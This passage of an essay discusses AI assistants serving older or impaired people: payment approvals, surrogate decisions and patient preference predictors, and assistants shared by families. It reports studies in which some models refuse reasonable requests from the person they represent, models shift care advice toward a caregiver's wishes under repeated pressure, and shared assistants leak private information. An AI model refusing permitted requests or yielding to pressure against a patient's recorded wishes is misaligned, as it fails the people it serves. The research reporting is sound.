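The case for requiring a second person's approval is strongest for financial decisions. Chang and colleagues note that people with mild cognitive impairment often have trouble paying bills, so even a mild case may justify requiring approval for large payments. A second person can be especially useful against scams in which the victim makes the payment himself. Passwords and face scans don't stop these payments, because the real customer is making them.

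The Reserve Bank of India's discussion paper *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026) cites 2.8 million reports of digital payment fraud in 2025, involving about ₹229 billion. It argues that a trusted person is unlikely to be under the same pressure as the account holder. If a caller has convinced a man that his grandson is in jail and needs bail within the hour, the man's daughter can ring the grandson.

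The doctors in Meng and colleagues' study also valued accountability. One physician said that hospitals bring people into these systems because the patients are vulnerable and "at least doctors are accountable". The same physician encouraged relatives to take part, but the argument applies less easily to them. A daughter who glances at her father's screen between meetings doesn't have a doctor's training, professional duty or licence that can be taken away, and she may be blamed if the AI system's advice turns out to be wrong.

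Banks face a similar temptation to pass responsibility to their customers. *Digital payments fraud safeguards must come with banks' accountability*, a 2026 editorial in the Indian newspaper Business Standard, argues that banks must still prevent fraud and compensate victims when customers get more control over their payments. By the same reasoning, a company whose assistant gives dangerous medical advice shouldn't be able to use a relative's approval as a defense.

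### The dignity of risk

The best-known argument against constant protection comes from disability services. It appears in Robert Perske's *The Dignity of Risk and the Mentally Retarded* (1972), whose title uses the usual term at the time for people with intellectual disabilities. Perske directed an association for them in Omaha and had visited Denmark and Sweden to see how services there let people take ordinary risks. To become full members of a youth club in Stockholm, disabled people had to learn to reach its city-centre rooms on their own. Leaders planned outings to an amusement park and then made an excuse to leave, so that the members had to entertain themselves. In Örebro, Perske watched a 19-year-old man with Down syndrome operate a punch press that could have crushed his hand.

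Perske argued that there can be a "dehumanizing indignity in safety" because overprotection smothers people, holds back their development and lowers them in the eyes of others. The Institute on Community Integration's *40 Big Ideas* calls the right to be in risky situations a basic foundation of the self-determination movement. Emily Shea Tanis and Clayton Lewis applied the idea to AI in 2020.

Perske's evidence consists of anecdotes, without accident figures that might show how much harm the freedom caused. Much of the argument also concerns growth. A young man who gets lost on his way home from the club may learn the route, while a man with dementia may get lost again the next week. But the argument about dignity doesn't depend on learning. The 67-year-old who resented consulting his family wanted to be recognized as an adult, and his illness is no reason to deny him that.

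Perske argued that people should have a fair and prudent share of risk, "commensurate with their functioning", not unlimited risk. An approval rule that treats everybody alike doesn't meet this standard, because it can take manageable decisions away from one person and still leave another exposed to serious harm. Even a separate rule for mild impairment would fit many people badly. *Design principles to Increase Technology Self-efficacy for Older Australians* (2026) notes that the condition may affect up to 20% of people over 65 and that its symptoms vary from person to person. One person may manage money well but lose track of conversations, while another may follow conversations easily but struggle with money.

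### A reminder and a bank transfer

An assistant can require a relative's approval for every change, or it can vary the check based on how much harm a mistake could do and whether the person could undo it.

Suppose, as an invented example, that one request in 50 is a mistake and a relative catches half of the mistakes. If a mistaken change to a reminder causes $5 worth of inconvenience, requiring approval saves an average of five cents per request. If a mistaken transfer loses $5,000, it saves an average of $50. Most people would wait an hour to save $50 but not to save five cents. This calculation also leaves out the indignity of asking permission, which the person suffers with every request, even though 49 in 50 are correct.

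An assistant can't always tell from the type of decision how much care it needs. The 60-year-old man didn't say what his reminder was for, and a reminder to take a medicine at a strict time deserves more care than one to go for a walk. A large transfer to a builder he has paid for years is also much safer than a transfer of the same amount to a stranger.

| Decision | Possible harm | Can he undo it? | Proportionate check |
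|---|---|---|---|
| Move the reminder for a walk | He misses the walk | Yes | None |
| Move the reminder for a medicine with strict timing | He takes a dose too early or too late | Only before he takes it | Ask him why, and suggest a pharmacist if the new time is outside his prescription |
| Pay a builder he knows | He pays the wrong amount | Usually | Ask him to confirm the amount |
| Send his savings to a new payee | He loses them | Often not | Delay the payment, explain the risk and encourage him to call someone he trusts |

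The Indian central bank's original proposal matched the risk quite well. A trusted person would have had to approve transfers above ₹50,000 (several hundred US dollars), while card payments to shops and regular bills would not have needed approval. Transfers above that amount made up nearly 92% of the money lost to reported fraud.

The proposal was less successful at identifying who needed help. It would have required approval for disabled people and everyone aged 70 or over, though they could opt out after waiting 24 hours. Among Meng and colleagues' participants, the age rule alone would have covered ten of the 22 people with mild impairment, five of the 11 with severe impairment and none of the 12 with moderate impairment. Some of the others might have qualified as disabled. But age did not predict severity in this group, and in the wider population the rule would also have covered millions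 of people over 70 with no impairment.

The Reserve Bank of India acknowledged that the trusted person would have no legal interest in the account but would still influence its payments. The trusted person might, however, have a personal interest. For example, a son who expects to inherit could block his mother's gift to a friend and call it caution. She could replace him only after a 24-hour wait, and she might be afraid to.

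In November 2026 the central bank published draft rules that would make the check voluntary. MK's *RBI draft* reports that the public can comment until 14 December and that most of the rules would take effect in July 2027. The draft rules also widen the definition of a bank's negligence, which would make it harder for banks to leave all the responsibility with customers and their relatives. According to the Free Press Journal's *RBI Proposes 'Stop Switch' To Block Digital Banking Debits Instantly*, customers would set the limit above which they want approval, and the approval would have to come within an hour.

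A customer who chooses both the limit and the person who gives approval has endorsed the check much more clearly than one who is subject to it because he turned 70. But many people at risk won't sign up, as with ChatGPT's Trusted Contact. The one-hour deadline may also mean that a payment is refused only because the relative couldn't respond in time, for example if a customer's daughter is on a flight when he needs to pay for an urgent repair.

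### Checks that leave the final decision with the customer

The central bank's discussion paper also suggested a one-hour delay for transfers of ₹10,000 or more. Customers could cancel during that hour, and the bank could ask them to reconfirm suspicious payments. This would interrupt the scammer's pressure without giving a relative a veto. Customers could exempt urgent payments and people they trust, although the paper notes that a scammer might talk them into using the exemption.

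At Monzo, a British online bank, other people can review a customer's transfer, but the customer can overrule them. According to Monzo's *Trusted Contacts*, customers who opt in can choose up to three people to look at limited details of a transfer. If one of them finds it suspicious, the bank tells the customer, who can still go ahead by passing a different security check. Monzo's *How to set up and manage Added Security* explains that customers set the daily amount above which they need an extra check. Instead of using a trusted contact, they can approve the payment from a saved location, such as home, or scan a private code.

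This respects the customer's authority, but it may not stop a determined scammer. A man on the phone with the scammer can ignore his daughter's warning and approve the payment. The Reserve Bank of India's paper describes a British rule that lets payment firms hold a transfer for up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. The firm has to explain the hold to the customer, and it can use the time to contact the other bank or the police. It seems safer to give this power to a bank than to a relative, who might block a gift in the hope of inheriting the money.

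An AI agent that handles payments could combine these methods. If a man with mild impairment tries to make a large transfer to a new payee, the agent could delay it, explain in plain words why it looks risky and offer to call the person he has chosen. If he still wants to pay, the decision should remain his unless the bank has grounds for a hold. If he can't understand the transfer even with help, the agent needs instructions from someone with legal authority over his money, and a relative's approval is not enough without that authority.

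### Adjusting the checks over time

Meng and colleagues recommend systems that adapt to the person as well as the decision. A system might simplify its guidance when someone answers slowly or seems frustrated, and relax its oversight when the person repeatedly shows sound judgement on low-stakes decisions. Doctors could help set the limits based on formal assessments.

Some of these signals are hard to interpret. A woman may answer slowly because she has arthritis or slept badly, and choosing sensible times for her reminders doesn't show that she can judge an investment. Frustration is a particularly risky signal, because a system that eases its restrictions when people complain will keep the tightest control over those who can no longer complain. An app can detect a large payment, a new payee or an irreversible step much more reliably than it can measure someone's judgement. It should therefore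 base its checks mainly on the decision being made, and tell people whenever it also adjusts those checks because of their impairment.

Meng and colleagues also want users to be able to see which decisions need someone else's involvement and why, and to mark the decisions they consider their own. The 60-year-old man could then mark his reminders as his own decision, and the woman whose son chose her settings could find out what he had turned off. The researchers want companies that test such systems to check whether users understand the answers and ever challenge them, because a caregiver's satisfaction doesn't show that the person still takes part.

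People with mild impairment can still explain what they find humiliating, so it would be valuable for them to say in advance which approvals they would accept later. But an early preference shouldn't bind someone for good. The 69-year-old who had come to like short answers might once have left instructions against them. An assistant can keep offering choices simple enough for the person to make, such as whether to take a walk before or after lunch. If a woman turns away whenever her husband takes over the phone to answer for her, a doctor or another relative should find out why.

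## Relatives and AI systems that speak for incapacitated patients

Some patients, such as those on a ventilator after a stroke, can't choose between two options or even turn away when a relative answers for them. *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010) studied 3,746 older Americans who had died and found that 42.5% had faced treatment decisions near the end of life. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* reports that at least 70% of deaths in American intensive care units follow a decision to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment, but only about 5% of patients can make such decisions themselves.

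When a patient can't make medical decisions, doctors turn to a surrogate, the legal proxy for those decisions. In most American states this is someone the patient appointed or, failing that, the closest available relative on a list in state law. Unlike a family hiding a diagnosis from a capable patient, a surrogate can't ask the patient what she wants. The decision therefore depends on what the relatives already know about her, and some researchers think an AI system could add to that knowledge or correct it.

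### Instructions, substituted judgement and best interests

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, imagine a man of 70 with severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. His doctors need to know whether to give him antibiotics. If he has an advance directive (a document that says which treatments he would accept) that covers antibiotics, they should follow it. Often there is no directive, or it mentions only ventilators. His surrogate should then use substituted judgement, which means deciding as he would have. If he once told his daughter that he'd rather die of a chest infection than of dementia, that suggests he would refuse the antibiotics. If nobody knows what he thought, the surrogate should consider his best interests, such as his comfort and chance of recovery.

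English law uses a single best-interests test and gives relatives less authority. Unless the man appointed an attorney for health decisions or a court has appointed someone, his doctor decides after consulting the family. His daughter might make the decision in Ohio, but in England she might only tell the doctor what she knows about him.

*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgement into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should decide the same way. Researchers have tested how well relatives answer the factual question.

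### How well relatives predict a patient's choices

Researchers can't ask an unconscious patient whether a relative guessed their wishes correctly, so most studies use hypothetical illnesses. In one study, patients imagined being in a coma after a major stroke, unable to breathe without a machine and unlikely to wake up. They said whether doctors should try to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predicted their answers.

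Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler combined 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were right 68% of the time. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right 50% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the next of kin, and discussing treatment beforehand didn't improve accuracy. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports from the same review that surrogates were right 79% of the time about treatment in the patient's current state of health, but only 58% of the time about treatment in dementia, a common reason for needing a surrogate.

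A later review of dementia scenarios, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median agreement of 71%. The results ranged from 33% to 100%, but half fell between 64% and 75%. The review also includes some evidence that talking can help. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were more accurate, and in a 1997 study of 60 pairs, so were surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher. However, *I Wish I Knew*, which looks at what older couples know about each other's wishes, concludes from earlier research that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to answer "don't know". A son who has talked briefly with his mother may therefore feel surer of her wishes without knowing them better.

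Relatives may predict a patient's wishes less accurately in a real emergency, when they are frightened and have to absorb medical facts quickly. They may also not be trying to predict those wishes. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates, mostly white, educated American women, focused more on the patient's well-being than on the patient's preferences.

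### A rule that ignores the relative

Shalowitz and colleagues cite a survey in which 75% of 1,311 American adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Suppose 100 patients in such a coma would divide the same way. A hospital that withdrew life support from every patient would follow the patient's wishes in 75 cases. Relatives who judge the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time would follow them in only 68, even though they know the patients.

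However, the rule is wrong about every patient in the minority. If relatives are equally accurate about both groups, they are right about 51 of the 75 patients who would refuse life support and 17 of the 25 who would want it. The rule is right about all 75 but none of the 25, all of whom die, compared with eight if relatives decide. Relatives also keep 24 patients alive against their wishes, which is a serious wrong, but the family can reconsider that decision later.

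A hospital might combine the rule with relatives' opinions. In this example, if a relative says the patient would want life support, the chance that the patient would refuse it drops from 75% to about 59%. Refusal is still the better guess, so a hospital interested only in the number of correct decisions would still overrule every relative who disagreed. But relatives' 68% accuracy is an average. A daughter who can repeat what her father said when his brother was on a ventilator is probably more reliable than that, and a nephew who rarely saw him is probably less reliable, so doctors should ask relatives how they know what the patient would want.

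Real patients' preferences can be even more alike than this. A study also called *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug or an alternative if they had a stroke. Surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 76.5% of the time overall, but in the three scenarios below, always guessing the more popular answer would have been more accurate.

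| Choice | Surrogates right | Popular answer right | Patients in the minority whom surrogates identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug or no treatment | 96% | 97.5% | 1 of 5 |
| The drug or a procedure to remove the clot | 87% | 90.5% | 2 of 19 |
| The drug or a standard clinical trial | 74% | 78.5% | 9 of 43 |

A relative is most useful when the patient wants something unusual, but these surrogates mostly failed to recognize such wishes. Kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance (1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance), was never higher than 0.18.

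Comparing 68% with 75% is still a little unfair to relatives, because the two figures come from different questions. Shalowitz and colleagues tested surrogates and a simple prediction rule on the same scenarios. The rule assumed that patients would want life-saving treatment if it gave them at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate, and would otherwise refuse it. It was right 78.5% of the time, about as often as surrogates (78.4%).

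### Patients who want their relatives to have discretion

People also have preferences about who decides. In 1992, Ashwini Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 dialysis patients to imagine having advanced Alzheimer's disease and to say how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override their instructions about dialysis. Of these patients, 39% would have given no leeway, 31% would have given complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. If a patient wants her husband to do what he can live with, a prediction that doesn't match her own choice may not be a mistake.

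A patient's preference about treatment can conflict with her preference about who decides. *Towards a shared and supported decision-making model* (Pujol, Foley and Hogan, 2025) discusses a woman of 63 with terminal bone cancer. She asked doctors to withdraw life-sustaining treatment because she didn't want to burden her daughter, a single mother of two, but at other times she wanted to live longer. She also asked the doctors to talk to her daughter and let her decide, and her daughter wanted every possible treatment. The woman still had capacity, so the doctors could keep talking to her. If she had lost it that week, a perfect prediction of her treatment choice might have supported stopping treatment, while a perfect prediction of her choice of decision-maker would have led the doctors to her daughter, who wanted it to continue.

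Such cases don't justify giving every relative discretion. In Sehgal's study, the largest group wanted to give none, and a patient who trusts her husband may not trust her brother. These differences are a reason to ask people, while they can answer, how strictly others should follow their instructions and who may depart from them. An advance directive that lists only treatments doesn't record these answers.

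### Predicting from other people's answers

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a more refined version of the simple rule. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then find which characteristics, such as age, education or religion, go with which answers. When a patient lost capacity, a doctor would enter her details and get the probability that she would want the treatment.

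Shalowitz and colleagues had suggested three uses for such a number. It could inform the surrogate's decision, replace the surrogate, or do whichever of these the patient had chosen in advance. The last option would respect both kinds of preference, but only for patients who had recorded their choice.

The main objection is that the prediction uses the wrong kind of evidence. A Catholic widow may want a feeding tube because of her faith or because she hopes to see a grandchild born, or she may not want one. A model may predict her choice correctly from the answers of other Catholic widows, but it doesn't use her own reasons. Relatives also generalise about people. A son who says "men his age don't want all that" is generalising from fewer cases, but a doctor can ask him whether his father ever said so.

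*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey answers from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether they would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about individual preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners. The best accuracy was 70.6%, measured on people whose answers weren't used to train the model.

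If a predictor is more accurate than the partners on the same question, that is good evidence that it can help. The size of the benefit depends on how evenly people were divided in their preferences. If two-thirds of them had wanted resuscitation, always guessing "yes" would have been right 67% of the time. A hospital should want to know how often a model identifies patients who disagree with the majority, since always guessing the majority's choice is already right for everyone else.

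### Predicting from the patient's own writing

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tried to answer the objection about evidence in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). They proposed the P4, a large language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT) that would be fine-tuned, or trained further, on a smaller collection of text by or about the patient. This text could include emails, social media posts, medical records and answers to questions about imaginary illnesses. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much she would want her family involved, and how sure she would be about each.

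Earp and colleagues describe S, a married 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state after a cardiac arrest. She left no directive, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The population model might predict that most women like her would refuse it, while the P4 might predict from her own writing that she would accept it. But few 26-year-olds write about feeding tubes, and a post that says "if I ever get like that, shoot me" may be a joke about something other than medical care.

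*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) extends this doubt, arguing that a P4 would be unnecessary or unhelpful even if it drew on individual evidence. If S wrote clearly about life support, her family can read what she wrote, and if she didn't, training a model on her holiday emails won't reveal what she thought. This argument is a little too simple, because useful evidence may be spread over ten years of messages that no family could read in a week. But that is a reason to build a good search tool rather than a P4. If the tool found six relevant messages, her husband and parents could read them and argue about what she meant, which they can't do with a percentage. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, the P4's proponents accept that some criticisms have weight but deny that they are reasons not to build it.

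One version of the P4 would also learn from relatives' answers about the patient, usually given after she has lost capacity, and could repeat their mistakes. Pujol and colleagues describe Mrs Mia, a composite of several real patients, who is 75 and has advanced cancer. Her son sleeps beside her bed and massages her to ease the pain. He asks a doctor to stop her regular morphine because she doesn't wish to be drowsy, and she never contradicts him. When she is alone with a nurse who gives her a dose, they sometimes smile and agree not to tell him. A P4 trained on the son's honest answers would predict that she wants less morphine than she accepts when he is out of the room.

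Tests so far have used a patient's answers to structured questions instead of old emails. Cheng reports in *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?* that OpenAI's GPT-4 predicted people's choices between treatments with about 70% accuracy after seeing a sample of their earlier choices. In one experiment, accuracy rose from 53% with five sample questions to 64% with ten, then levelled off. Newer models may do better than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, but there may be a limit to any model's accuracy because people change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably.

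Researchers at the National University of Singapore are developing a P4 that also relies on asking patients. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns what matters to someone by taking them through a series of scenarios. This seems a better use of the technology than inferring S's preferences from her posts, because the patient can correct the system while she is well. It would not help S, because nobody had asked her about her preferences.

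### Fifteen people train ACPAgent

The Singapore prototype in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* shows what this kind of asking might be like. Kellie Yu Hui Sim and colleagues invited 15 people aged 41 to 68 to four workshops. Six couldn't name anyone they would trust to decide for them.

Each participant told the prototype, ACPAgent, which daily activities and goals mattered most, and rated how much pain and expense they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five situations, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of a terminal illness with relatives in dispute. In each, they first decided whether they would want cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), then saw ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons. They could then correct it and change their preferences. ACPAgent ran on GPT-4o with the participant's latest answers in its instructions, so the "training" was simulated.

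Participants agreed with ACPAgent in 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), but it correctly predicted their original choice in 56 (about 75%). In the other nine, it recommended the opposite of what they had just chosen, and its reasoning persuaded them. Guessing the group's more popular answer in each situation would have been right in 53.

The nine changes of mind may be a good or a bad sign. One woman said that she didn't know how to speak for herself, but the bot gave her words for what she felt. Another participant complained that it was "just very agreeable". In *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, Kenny Choo, who led the research, told Asia Research News that high agreement could mean that the system had captured someone's values, or that people had simply gone along with it. Choo also warned that someone who adopts the system's phrasing may adopt its position too. A human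 supporter can have the same effect, but a patient's friends don't usually all reason in the same way.

Several participants wanted ACPAgent to defend their wishes against their families. A 62-year-old woman thought it would sometimes be better than "your own relatives that want you to live no matter what", and she would trust it more than a doctor. A 51-year-old woman said that other people's emotions shouldn't override wishes she had expressed with a clear mind. A 45-year-old man's mother had wanted a quiet death, but in the panic of her last hours he told the doctor the wrong thing.

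One widow mostly chose CPR, although she knew that it often fails, so that her children would feel they had tried. "I die doesn't matter," she said, explaining that the guilt would fall on those left behind. A system that recorded only "wants CPR" would miss her reason, which would matter a great deal if her children later told the doctors that they could bear to let her go.

Others wanted a human to approve whatever ACPAgent decided. One participant trusted it because she had trained it, but wanted somebody to witness the process because it felt cold with "just me and the bot". Another trusted only a doctor, and a third said that a decision about life support was too painful for a bot to make. Singapore's law already leaves the final decision with people. Doctors there must consider the patient's best interests, and neither a care plan nor an appointed proxy can dictate a decision about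 resuscitation.

If an AI system is meant to defend the patient's wishes, requiring human sign-off causes little difficulty when the human is a doctor or an independent advocate, but much more when the human is the relative the patient wanted protection from. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea of using a predictor. But a major theme was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. If the relative can decide whether anyone consults the predictor, it can't protect the patient from that relative. The patient could address this by stating in an advance directive that the doctors must see the record, whatever the relative thinks of it.

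### Relief for families and blurred responsibility

Deciding for a dying relative can do lasting harm to the person who decides. *The Effect on Surrogates of Making Treatment Decisions for Others* (Wendler and Rid, 2011) reviewed 40 studies covering 2,854 surrogates. According to HealthDay's *Proxy decision makers may have lasting emotional burden*, surrogates often suffered emotionally for months, and sometimes years. Hearing the patient's wishes in the patient's own words might spare relatives some of this distress. One ACPAgent participant wanted to hear her mother's wishes this way so that she wouldn't feel guilty about having made the wrong decision for her.

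Surrogates can also feel relieved because they think somebody else decided. Sim and Choo (2026), in *Redistributing Voice and Responsibility*, argue that AI systems in care change who speaks, who decides and who bears responsibility. A system with clear limits can ease the surrogate's burden, but one that seems to reinterpret the patient's preferences can displace the surrogate's judgement even if it has no formal authority. Their argument draws partly on the ACPAgent workshops, so it isn't independent evidence. For example, a system might estimate an 80% chance that a man would refuse a ventilator, and his daughter might agree to withdraw it because she thinks the hospital has worked out the answer. If the doctor believes the daughter decided, and the company's contract describes its product as only advisory, then nobody involved thinks they made the decision.

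Sim and Choo want systems to keep responsibility traceable. The hospital could record who made the decision, the system's output and why that person accepted or rejected it. This would take away some of the daughter's relief, but the relief she still felt would come from knowing more about her father, which seems better.

Some ACPAgent participants also hoped that an AI system would be neutral, since it has no inheritance to gain and no grief. It can still be easy to sway. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) tested how far models' advice about a patient's care shifts towards what a caregiver wants. By the fifth turn of the conversation, models had switched their advice in 15.2% of cases when the caregiver was neutral and in 44.7% when the caregiver favoured an inferior option, though the patient's preferences were the same in both versions. Patients who favoured the inferior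 option swayed the models about as much as caregivers did. But when a patient is in a coma, a relative can keep arguing with the system without the patient being able to respond. An AI system meant to defend a patient's wishes should therefore show what the patient recorded and leave it unchanged, however long a relative argues.

Patients with no suitable relative have the most to gain from an AI surrogate. Choo points out that their alternative may be nothing, or "a stranger who has never met them". Someone must still be able to stop a treatment that has become cruel. An independent advocate with a good record of the patient's own answers would know much more about the patient than a stranger does now. No hospital had put an AI surrogate into use by October 2025, according to Ars Technica's *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live or die?*

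In a February 2026 article in *AI and Ethics*, London and colleagues use the term "agency transfer points" in discussing how to prepare for responsibility for part of an older person's care passing to somebody else. AI systems can help people stay independent for longer, but the handover may still come. One policy they consider would require older people to make a contingency plan before using such a system. This would prompt conversations that families avoid, but it would also exclude people with nobody to name, such as six of the 15 in the ACPAgent study, unless the plan could name a professional or simply record their wishes.

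Suppose the 78-year-old man with the Thursday swimming class has a severe stroke, and the doctors ask his daughter whether he would want a ventilator. He had authorised her to see his conversations with his assistant, so she asks it what he would say. In March he told it that he had hated seeing his brother on a machine, and in June that he'd put up with almost anything to be at his granddaughter's wedding. The assistant should show her both messages with their dates and tell her that he never discussed a ventilator for himself. It shouldn't turn the messages into a percentage chance that he would agree, or answer in his voice. She can ask the doctors whether he has any chance of recovering by the wedding, and she may know, though the assistant doesn't, that he and his granddaughter have since stopped speaking.

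## Several family members giving instructions to one assistant

Doctors usually know which relative speaks for an unconscious patient, but few households decide in advance whose instructions an assistant should follow. Suppose a widow who recently had a fall has an AI assistant on a smart speaker in her kitchen. Her daughter bought it and holds the account, and her son uses it when he visits. On Saturday the son tells the assistant to arrange a tour of a care home. On Sunday the mother tells it to cancel the tour. On Monday the daughter asks it to find someone who could come in every morning. If the assistant treats all three as one user and follows the latest instruction, as OpenAI's chain of command prescribes for messages of equal authority, the plan depends on who spoke to it last.

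A woman interviewed for *You Can't Just Automate It* (2026), a study of how families manage energy at home, asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She thought technology could help only after the family had agreed on things like whether children should set the temperature in their own rooms.

### How home assistants tell people apart

Amazon's and Google's assistants both recognise people by voice. According to Amazon's *What Is Alexa Voice ID?*, the mother can hear her own calendar, send her own messages and receive reminders on her own phone. The household can also restrict voice purchases to members Alexa recognises. Some Amazon devices with screens can also recognise people by face.

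Adults can share one Alexa account without sharing a password. According to Amazon's *About Sharing Your Alexa Experience in the Alexa App*, the account owner invites the others, who each create a profile and can then manage the speakers, smart home devices and shared features such as voice purchasing. The son would therefore have much the same control over the speaker in his mother's kitchen as she has. Even if he has his own Amazon account, he needs a profile on his sister's, because Amazon's *What Are Alexa Profiles?* says that profiles from other accounts don't get individual treatment.

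Google's equivalent is Voice Match, which lets each family member get personal results from the same speaker (Persaud, 2026, *How to turn on personal results on your Google Home*). If someone turns Voice Match off for the whole home, the assistant stops recognising anyone and stops giving personal results (Google, *Set up and manage Voice Match for your home or devices*). The people who manage the household can also restrict searches of its camera recordings to recognised voices (Google, *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*).

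Both companies separate calendars and messages more clearly than they separate what the assistant remembers. Amazon's list of what a voice ID personalises doesn't mention what people tell the assistant in conversation. Google's assistant can use saved household details, such as a nanny's name, to answer questions about camera recordings, according to Android Authority's *Google Home is getting faster, better with context* (2026). If the daughter saves the name of her mother's morning helper, the son could presumably ask what time the helper left. That would be useful if the helper didn't turn up, but the mother may not want her son to check on her mornings.

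Voice recognition also works better for some people than for others. *You Can't Just Automate It* mentions a voice assistant that responded more reliably to a man called Henry than to a woman called Megan. If a mother's speech is slow or faint, the speaker might respond more reliably to her children than to her. Even perfect recognition would only identify the speaker, and someone who picks up her phone or uses her login can avoid the voice check. None of these settings establishes whose opinion should count most when the family disagrees about where she should live.

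### Tests with several users

Researchers have started to test how language models handle several users, and one test, *GateMem* (2026), includes households. It uses 23 invented household histories, each about 224 turns long, with a cast that can include older relatives, adult children, caregivers, cleaners and guests. They all give information to the same assistant, update it and sometimes ask the assistant to forget it. The researchers then ask 552 questions, split equally among legitimate requests, attempts to learn something the asker shouldn't know, and attempts to recover deleted information.

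The researchers compared several kinds of memory. The simplest gives the model the full history every time. Another retrieves only a few relevant passages, along with labels showing who may see them.

| Model and memory | Legitimate requests answered properly | Access checks failed | Deletion checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, full history | 73.4% | 16.8% | 11.4% |
| GPT-5.4, labelled passages | 39.1% | 14.7% | 14.1% |
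| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, full history | 85.3% | 17.9% | 2.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, labelled passages | 41.3% | 19.6% | 12.5% |

With the full history, both models failed about one access check in six. With the labels, they answered roughly half as many legitimate requests and still revealed secrets about as often. The test told the models who was asking. An assistant in a real kitchen would sometimes get that wrong as well, although real relatives may try to extract secrets less often than the people in these histories do.

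*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models in imaginary workplaces with office staff of different ranks. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out instructions correctly 94.2% of the time when requests were compatible and 86.8% when they conflicted. In another task, unauthorised staff tried to get confidential information over ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the last. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy, but only 60.4 for helping people entitled to an answer. A family may use the same assistant for years, so a gradual loss of discretion matters more to them than a high score at the start.

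The models had the most trouble arranging meetings. The best of them, GLM-5.3, found a time that suited everyone in 80.1% of cases. When the researchers repeated the task with four models and let a single organiser speak for all the participants, the success rate rose by 15 to 32 percentage points. A family could presumably get better results by appointing the daughter as spokesperson, but the assistant would then have only the daughter's account of what the mother wants.

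One experiment gave the highest authority to someone with a junior job title and told the models that rank depended on who owned the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, apparently because it still deferred somewhat to senior titles. A model could similarly favour a confident middle-aged son over his elderly mother, though nobody tested that.

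Family members often need to share part of a fact without revealing the rest. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) give the example of a worker whose coworkers need to know that she is busy from ten to eleven, but not that she has a medical appointment. They tested 265 such scenarios, in which users share one system and a solution that protects everyone's privacy always exists. Every design they tried improved privacy but made the system somewhat less useful. The systems were also more likely to pass on private information when it looked relevant to the task. In a discussion about a mother's care, nearly everything looks relevant, including her son's debts and her daughter's bad back.

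Loyalty is easier to define when an AI agent serves only one person. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, tested 13 models that represented someone against an outsider, such as a buyer trying to discover a seller's lowest price. Nine failed less than 20% of the time, while three failed more than half the time, mostly by refusing reasonable requests from the person they represented. In the kitchen, the assistant serves both the mother and her son, so it can't simply treat his questions as an outsider's attempts to get the better of her.

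In the office tests, the researchers decided who outranked whom and checked whether the models followed that ranking. This family's problem is how to combine its members' preferences, which Yang and colleagues leave to future work.

### Learning what several people want

Computer scientists have studied that problem mathematically. In an assistance game, a robot acts for a person without knowing at first what she wants, and it learns from what she does. She has good reason to teach it well, because they share a goal. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) considers a robot that acts for several people with different wishes. The robot has to learn what each person wants and then combine their preferences, for example by choosing whatever gives the highest total satisfaction. But each person cares about their own satisfaction, not the total, so they may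 do better by misleading the robot.

In one simulation, two people each showed a robot a route across a small grid, and the robot inferred from the routes what people like. When the two had similar tastes, the second person did best by showing the route she really preferred. When the first person wanted something quite different, the second person did better by showing a misleading route, because it moved the robot's estimate back towards her own tastes.

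The same thing can happen in the kitchen. Suppose the assistant asks each family member to score three plans from 0 to 10, and their honest answers are as follows.

| Plan | Mother | Son | Daughter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at home as now | 10 | 2 | 3 | 15 |
| Move to a care home | 0 | 9 | 8 | 17 |
| Hire help at home | 6 | 7 | 8 | 21 |

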